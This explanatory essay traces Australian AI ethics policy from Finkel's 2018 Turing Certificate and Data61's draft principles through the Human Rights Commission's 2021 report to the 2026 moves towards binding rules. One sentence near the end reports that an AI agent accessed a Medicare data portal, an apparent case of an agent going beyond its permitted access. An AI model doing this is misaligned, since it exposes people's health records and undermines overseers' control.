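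The final report came out in May 2021, more than a year late, with 38 recommendations. *Human Rights and Technology Final Report • Summary* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021) set out much stricter rules for government than for business. The law should require a federal agency to carry out a human rights impact assessment, with public consultation, before using AI to make administrative decisions. The agency would have to check that the system complied with Australia's treaty obligations, that legislation authorised it, and that human decision-makers could review its decisions. It would also have to tell people when AI had materially helped to decide their case and how to challenge the result, and they would have a right to an independent review. If an agency could not produce reasons or a technical explanation for a decision, it should not make that decision.

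These rules would have suited Robodebt better than Data61's risk assessment, because the Commission's assessment includes a direct question about legal authority. The answer would still have depended on the agency's honesty, but public consultation would have given outsiders a chance to object.

Companies would also have to notify people about significant decisions that used AI, and the law would presume companies liable for their decisions regardless of how they made them. But the Commission only wanted to encourage companies, through the voluntary AI Ethics Principles, to carry out impact assessments. This is surprisingly soft, since a bank's decision can hurt someone as badly as a government department's.

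The Commission defended its facial recognition moratorium as limited. It would end once Parliament passed effective safeguards and, as Biometric Update's *Australian HRC calls for partial facial recognition moratorium* explained, would cover only decisions that affect legal or similarly significant rights. For example, police could not use a face match to decide whom to arrest, but people could still unlock their phones. Sadler's *HRC calls for an AI Safety Commissioner* reports that Santow urged federal, state, territory and local governments to hold off.

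The AI Safety Commissioner would be an independent statutory office that would advise Parliament, guide agencies and companies, and train existing regulators. It would have to consider the effect of AI on vulnerable people. Fifteen of the 38 recommendations concerned disability, including a new legal standard for accessible digital technology, more captions and audio description, and cheaper broadband.

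### What Australia had adopted by late 2026

The government does not appear to have published a formal response to the 38 recommendations. Instead, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet consulted on automated decisions and AI regulation in 2022. Ai Group's *PMC Automated Decision Making and AI Regulation Issues Paper* was one of the responses. When the Industry Department's successor ran another consultation in 2023, the Commission called for an AI Act and an AI regulator, according to SEN.news' *AHRC Calls For Face Recognition Moratoriam To Protect Human Rights*. The Commission made 47 recommendations this time. In December 2025 the government decided to rely mainly on existing laws.

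The Commission got more of what it wanted in privacy law than in any other area. Parliament amended the Privacy Act in 2024, and since June 2025 Australians have been able to sue for serious invasions of privacy, which both the Commission and the privacy groups had wanted.

The same amendments require organisations covered by the Act to disclose automated decision-making from 10 December 2026. Their privacy policies must state what kinds of personal information their computer programs use to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could significantly affect people, and what kinds of decisions these are. The duty covers simple automation as well as AI, so it would apply to a scheme like Robodebt.

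But a privacy policy is a poor substitute for the notice the Commission recommended. Under the Commission's plan, a bank that used AI to refuse a woman a loan would tell her it had done so. Under the new duty, she would have to find the bank's privacy policy and work out that it applied to her, and the policy would not explain why she was refused. In 2023 the government agreed to give people a right to ask how such decisions are made, but it left that right out of the 2024 amendments.

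Australia never adopted the facial recognition moratorium. After the consumer group Choice reported that businesses were using the technology without adequate safeguards, the Australia Institute's *A moratorium on facial recognition tech is required* renewed the call for one. A 2023 law limits the federal government's own face-matching services, mostly to checking that people are who they claim to be, but does not cover cameras in shops.

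The closest equivalent to the proposed AI Safety Commissioner is the AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in November 2025 and planned to open in early 2026. It has a budget of about A$30 million, roughly the cost of the entire 2018 AI package. It is meant to test advanced AI systems, monitor risks and share its findings with regulators. Under the Commission's proposal, the commissioner would have done some of the same work and, like the institute, would have had no power to punish anyone.

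The main difference is that the institute is less independent than the commissioner the Commission proposed. It is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which also promotes the AI industry, and no statute protects it from a minister who dislikes its advice. Its focus is also more technical. The Commission wanted the commissioner, or another expert body, to audit every current or proposed use of AI in federal government decisions, whereas an agency planning a new welfare system has no duty to show it to the institute.

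## From the public debate to the 2019 AI Ethics Principles

Ten days after the May 2018 Budget, the Chief Scientist, Alan Finkel, proposed a trustmark to reward ethical companies without passing a law. He called it the Turing Certificate, after the British mathematician Alan Turing, in a Sydney speech, *Artificial Intelligence – a matter of trust* (2018). A year later, many people who responded to Data61's draft doubted that a voluntary approach would be enough.

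### The Turing Certificate

A company that wanted the certificate would submit to an independent audit of its product, its business processes and its continuing compliance. Finkel wanted the auditors to look at the company as well as the product because software changes after its release. He pointed out that a washing machine is the same after five years, while an app may be radically different after five weeks. Companies that passed could display a stamp, and customers would look for it as they look for the Fairtrade logo on coffee.

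Finkel expected companies to object to the cost. He had once run a company that made a device for surgeons to insert into people's brains, and had assumed that meeting international manufacturing standards would be an ordeal. Instead, the standards helped the company compete, and it applied them to its non-medical products too. But users of a free app have much less reason to pay for quality than hospitals buying brain implants.

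He proposed that government agencies, as bigger customers, demand the stamp, because their contracts would make even a voluntary certificate valuable. Richard Kimber, co-founder of the AI start-up Daisee, backed the certificate at the same event, according to Government News' *Government should lead AI certification*.

In July, at the launch of the Commission's project, Finkel said the certificate would suit only low-risk consumer technology, such as phone apps and home assistants. An expert body would write the standards with consumer groups and industry. Finkel (2018) had already written in The Conversation that people would expect a government department to vet an algorithm that replaced social workers in predicting which children would be violent. Certification works by helping customers choose, so it would not suit a child protection agency, which families cannot switch.

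Finkel endorsed Michael Pezzullo's "Golden Rule" for government decisions. Pezzullo, the head of the Department of Home Affairs, held that no AI system should take away a person's right or entitlement unless someone could trace the decision to an accountable human. Robodebt would have formally met this rule, because the head of the department that ran it was legally responsible for its decisions.

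The July limit to low-risk uses is hard to reconcile with the purchasing idea. In May, Finkel had named recruitment, decision-making and service delivery as government uses, and these are often not low-risk. Agencies could have treated the stamp as a minimum and added stricter checks, but he did not say so in either speech.

Daniel Stoljar, a philosopher at the Australian National University (ANU), objected that Finkel had treated two kinds of AI as one. In *Artificial Intelligence: Psychological Reality or Technological Mimicry?*, Stoljar distinguished machines that would really think, because they had computational systems like those behind human thought, from machines that only mimic what people do. He considered the thinking machines too far off to need rules. He thought the mimicking machines raise urgent questions, but that these are old questions about technology and the people who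 control it, and that it is those people the public needs to be able to trust.

This objection applies more to Finkel's language than to his certificate, which Stoljar agreed might help. An audit of a company's processes already checks the people behind the machine. Stoljar's confidence that thinking machines were remote is harder to share in 2026, but his point about whom to trust does not depend on it.

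No Australian government appears to have introduced the certificate. The nearest equivalent is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard that auditors can use to certify how an organisation manages AI. It does not cover individual products, and few shoppers will have heard of it.

### Can a net benefit excuse harm?

The Industry Department received more than 130 written submissions on Data61's draft, and 116 of the submitters agreed to publication. Most supported having principles, but they disagreed about whether these eight were the right ones. The Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA) called the eight "a strong framework" in its *Submission to the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science consultation* (2019). A week later, the Australian Academy of Science, an ACOLA member, wrote with ANU researchers in *Comments on "Artificial Intelligence"* that the eight were an ad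 hoc collection with no structure.

The first of the draft principles required an AI system's benefits to exceed its costs. Suppose a welfare agency's software saves a million taxpayers A$10 each but wrongly cuts off 1,000 poor people, who lose A$2,000 each. The software passes because its benefits total A$10 million and its costs only A$2 million, even though the people who bear the costs are not the ones who benefit.

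The Australian Academy of Science and its co-authors argued that a net-benefit test assumes some harm is acceptable, which contradicts the second principle, "do no harm". The contradiction is mostly with that principle's title, since its text banned systems designed to harm or deceive people but only told organisations to minimise other bad effects. The University of Melbourne asked from whose perspective the net benefit would be measured, and noted that nobody can be sure of a new technology's costs in advance. It preferred to ask what harm the developer intended or could have foreseen. The digital rights group Access Now (2019) wanted to base the framework on human rights and insisted that unintended harm is still harm.

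But the critics accepted that some AI should be allowed even if it harms some people. The Academy and ANU pointed out that every technology does, so the fair comparison is with the human decisions that AI would replace. Melbourne saw a clear ethical case for automated vehicles if they were likely to prevent many road deaths.

Adding up benefits and costs is therefore a reasonable but incomplete test. In the welfare example, the agency could compensate all 1,000 people out of the savings, but the net-benefit principle did not require it to. Melbourne's proposal for a quick, affordable remedy outside the courts would have filled that gap.

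### Is obeying the law an ethical principle?

The third draft principle required AI systems to comply with the law. The Academy and ANU called it redundant. They thought it more useful to work out how existing law applies to each use of AI, and then write new law where there were gaps. They argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, like the combustion engine, and that it would make little sense to certify combustion engines in general rather than regulate leaf blowers and tanks separately.

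Melbourne supported the principle but noted that it did not address whether the law itself was good enough. Carolyn McKay, a law lecturer at the University of Sydney, gave a reason for doubt in her submission, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Wisconsin's highest court had ruled that a lower court acted lawfully when it used a secret COMPAS score to help sentence a man. McKay argued that the proceedings were still defective because the secrecy put the defendant at a disadvantage against the state, and because a judge who sees a risk score may give it too much weight.

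McKay wanted to add a principle of legitimacy, under which a justice system must earn its authority by giving reasons that people can examine and challenge. She derived it from the draft's principles of fairness, transparency, contestability and accountability, so a system that followed all four would need little more to be legitimate. But her example shows why legal compliance cannot replace those principles.

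Robodebt is the best argument for keeping the legal principle. The welfare authorities ran the scheme for years without legal authority for debts based on income averaging alone. They needed a reminder to check the law, although they could have ignored it.

### Can voluntary principles work?

The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, wanted an enforceable, rights-based framework with effective regulation and oversight. It argued that "there can be no proper form of contestability without enforceability". The case for enforcement is strongest for contestability, because a customer's right to challenge a bank's decision has little effect if the bank can refuse to hear the challenge.

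Others wanted less than a fully binding framework. Melbourne asked for penalties where the principles restated legal requirements, and for a Technology Commissioner within the Australian Human Rights Commission. McKay cited scholars who supported a body to audit algorithms. The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN) called for compliance and enforcement procedures. In its *Submission to Department of Industry, Innovation and Science*, the Consumer Policy Research Centre supported an ethics framework alongside stronger consumer law. ACOLA preferred to regulate through existing institutions and to give agencies and smaller businesses advice on buying AI.

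The case for voluntary principles is better than some critics allowed. A court could not easily enforce "net benefits" or "fairness" as the draft worded them, so binding rules would have needed much more precise wording. Uses of AI also differ, since a dating app does not owe its users the same justification that a welfare agency does. The Academy and ANU wanted new laws for some uses but thought softer norms suited others.

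In November 2019, the government answered that regulation might have to supplement the framework, but only where there were "clear regulatory gaps" and the market had failed to fix them. The blog post *If society seeks or needs responsible development and use of AI technologies* objected that by the time anyone had diagnosed a market failure, it would be too late to start drafting regulation. Paul Shetler, who had run the government's Digital Transformation Office, told InnovationAus that the principles were a PR exercise and would not change what companies did.

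Shetler's prediction is probably right for a company that profits from a harmful system. Principles are more likely to work with a company that wants to avoid harm but does not know how. However, affected people cannot tell which kind they are dealing with.

### What people meant by contestability

Data61's draft may have been the first framework of its kind to make contestability a separate principle. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, used the submissions to find out what people thought contestability meant. Lyons read all 116 published submissions and searched them for words such as "contest", "appeal", "redress" and "compensation". Sixty-five contained at least one. She then coded the relevant passages and grouped them into themes.

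Some submitters valued contestability for itself, as part of living in a democracy. Others saw it as a means to fairness, autonomy or accountability. The Academy and ANU took the second view and would have made contestability part of accountability. Lyons and colleagues warned that an organisation might then offer an explanation or an audit and decide that it need not hear appeals.

Submitters broadly agreed that contestability should protect individuals, and most imagined the procedures people already use to challenge human decisions. An organisation would review its own decision first, and then an ombudsman, a regulator or a court might look at it. Many wanted a human reviewer, though National Australia Bank warned that human review could introduce bias and inconsistency. Only a few, including the AI Now Institute in New York, considered software with built-in ways to challenge a decision.

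The submissions were much vaguer about how an appeal would begin. A person must first learn that a decision was made, get an explanation and find out where to complain, but none of the 65 described that last step in any detail. They also left open who would decide whether an effect was "significant" enough to challenge. Microsoft wanted people to be able to challenge a whole AI system, not just its algorithm, and several submitters wanted group claims, since a biased system may harm people because of the group they belong to.

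Lyons and colleagues acknowledged that their sample came mostly from universities and companies, so it shows what institutions thought rather than what affected people wanted. Miller had contributed to Melbourne's submission, but one submission among 65 is unlikely to have changed the findings.

Lyons and colleagues' best evidence about the limits of contestability is the Robodebt scheme. People could appeal to a tribunal, which overturned debts for reasons that applied to the whole scheme. But the government kept sending letters, and many recipients never appealed. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action. Lyons and colleagues concluded that appeals should be the last safeguard, after lawful design, consultation and independent monitoring.

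### The final eight

The government published the final principles on 7 November 2019. *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2019) lists them in full.

| Draft, April 2019 | Final, November 2019 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Generates net-benefits | Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | Drops the test of benefits against costs |
| Do no harm | None | Dropped, though other principles cover deception and safety |
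| Regulatory and legal compliance | None | Dropped |
| None | Human-centred values | New: human rights, diversity and autonomy |
| None | Reliability and safety | New: systems should work as intended |
| Privacy protection | Privacy protection and security | Adds data security |
| Fairness | Fairness | Adds inclusion and accessibility |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | Tells people about significant effects only, but lets them find out when they are dealing with AI |
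| Contestability | Contestability | Requires a significant effect, but covers groups and the environment |
| Accountability | Accountability | Adds human oversight |

Most of the draft's "musts" became "shoulds", which made no legal difference because the document was voluntary. Some of the explanatory text improved on the draft. Under the final text, organisations should give reasonable justifications for outcomes, including the key factors, so a woman refused a loan should learn why, as well as what data the software used. The final principles also cover reliability, which matters because Data61's sample risk assessment did not include how often a system gets things wrong.

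The explanation of human-centred values allows interference with certain rights only where it is "reasonable, necessary and proportionate". This test deals with the welfare example better than weighing costs and benefits does, because the agency could not call its wrongful cuts necessary if a phone call to each person would have prevented most of them.

Which changes the submissions caused is hard to prove. In *Businesses ready to test AI ethics principles*, Andrews called the framework the outcome of extensive consultations but did not link any particular change to the feedback. The clearest links are to requests for more attention to security, practical guidance and possible regulation, which are listed in CMO's *CBA, NAB, Telstra sign on for AI ethics principles trial*. The government added security to the privacy principle, published a guide to applying the principles, and accepted that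 regulation might follow. The telecommunications group Communications Alliance had wanted a separate principle on security, according to Computerworld's *Banks, Telstra and Microsoft sign up for AI ethics 'trial'*.

Other changes match what submitters wanted, though the submissions may not have caused them. The final text dropped the legal principle, which the Academy and ANU had called redundant, and the net-benefit test, which several submitters had criticised. It also mentions two things Melbourne had asked for: accessible technology and systems robust enough to resist attacks, such as tiny changes to an image that fool the software reading it.

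The OECD's AI principles are another likely source for the new principles. Australia and the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted them in May 2019, while the consultation was open. They include wellbeing, "human-centred values", and robustness, security and safety. Their wording is so close to that of the new Australian principles that the government was probably bringing its list into line with the OECD's, regardless of what the submissions had asked for.

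The final principles did not include the enforcement that some submitters wanted. They also omitted Melbourne's proposed principle on consent and McKay's on legitimacy. Melbourne had complained that singling out AI might encourage organisations to call their systems something else, and the final text did not fully address this. It defined AI as technology that works "without explicit guidance from a human being", so the operator of a fixed formula like Robodebt's could argue that the formula was explicit guidance and so its system was not AI.

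### Trying the principles out

Five companies agreed to test the principles: NAB, the Commonwealth Bank, Telstra, Microsoft and Flamingo AI, which made AI assistants. Andrews wanted to know whether the principles would "deliver practical benefits and translate into real world solutions". All five companies made or used AI and had volunteered, so the trial could not show whether reluctant companies would follow the principles.

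The government later published case studies of businesses testing the principles. The Commonwealth Bank tested them on an app feature that predicts a customer's bills, and NAB tested them on face recognition for checking customers' identities. A wrong bill forecast is usually a small nuisance, so the Commonwealth Bank's pilot offers little guidance on applying the principles to software that refuses loans.

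Researchers at CSIRO, including Schleiger and Hajkowicz from the team behind the draft, later interviewed scientists and engineers at the agency who designed AI systems. They asked how the designers' work compared with the eight principles, and found tensions between the principles. For example, a medical system may become more reliable with more patient records, but collecting those records puts privacy at risk. The principles have no order of priority, so designers have to settle such conflicts case by case. The interviewees worked at a public agency and were talking to colleagues, and engineers under commercial pressure might have described harder choices.

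### Where the principles stand in late 2026

The principles remain voluntary, and for businesses the government has largely replaced them. On 21 October 2025 it published the Guidance for AI Adoption, which sets out six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the guidance "evolves" the eight principles and the ten guardrails of a later voluntary safety standard. Since December 2025 the department's page has described the principles mostly in the past tense. Fairness, privacy and contestability no longer have their own headings in the new guidance's six practices.

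The principles have lasted better inside government. In June 2024, federal, state and territory ministers based their shared approach to checking government AI on them, as set out in the Department of Finance's *National framework for the assurance of AI in government* (2024). All eight principles inform the framework's practices, and it covers buying AI as well as building it. But the framework is a commitment between governments and does not give citizens a new right to sue.

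In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government set aside an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI, but it moved back towards binding rules in 2026. In July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory requirements for large data centres and an Office of AI to coordinate policy (Gilbert + Tobin, *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres*, 2026). In August, he discussed new AI laws with state and territory leaders (Prime Minister of Australia, *Meeting of National Cabinet*, 2026).

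*Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) reported that the government intends to legislate in early 2027. The government's first proposals cover data centres of 30 megawatts or more and safety conditions for training the most advanced models, including a duty to report incidents. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reported that the government has also proposed an AI safety regulator, after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal.

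Those first proposals are more about building powerful AI than about its everyday use. A bank that uses ordinary software to refuse a loan does not run a giant data centre or train a frontier model. So apart from the privacy-policy disclosures due from 10 December 2026, its customer would still depend on general laws, such as those on discrimination and consumer protection.
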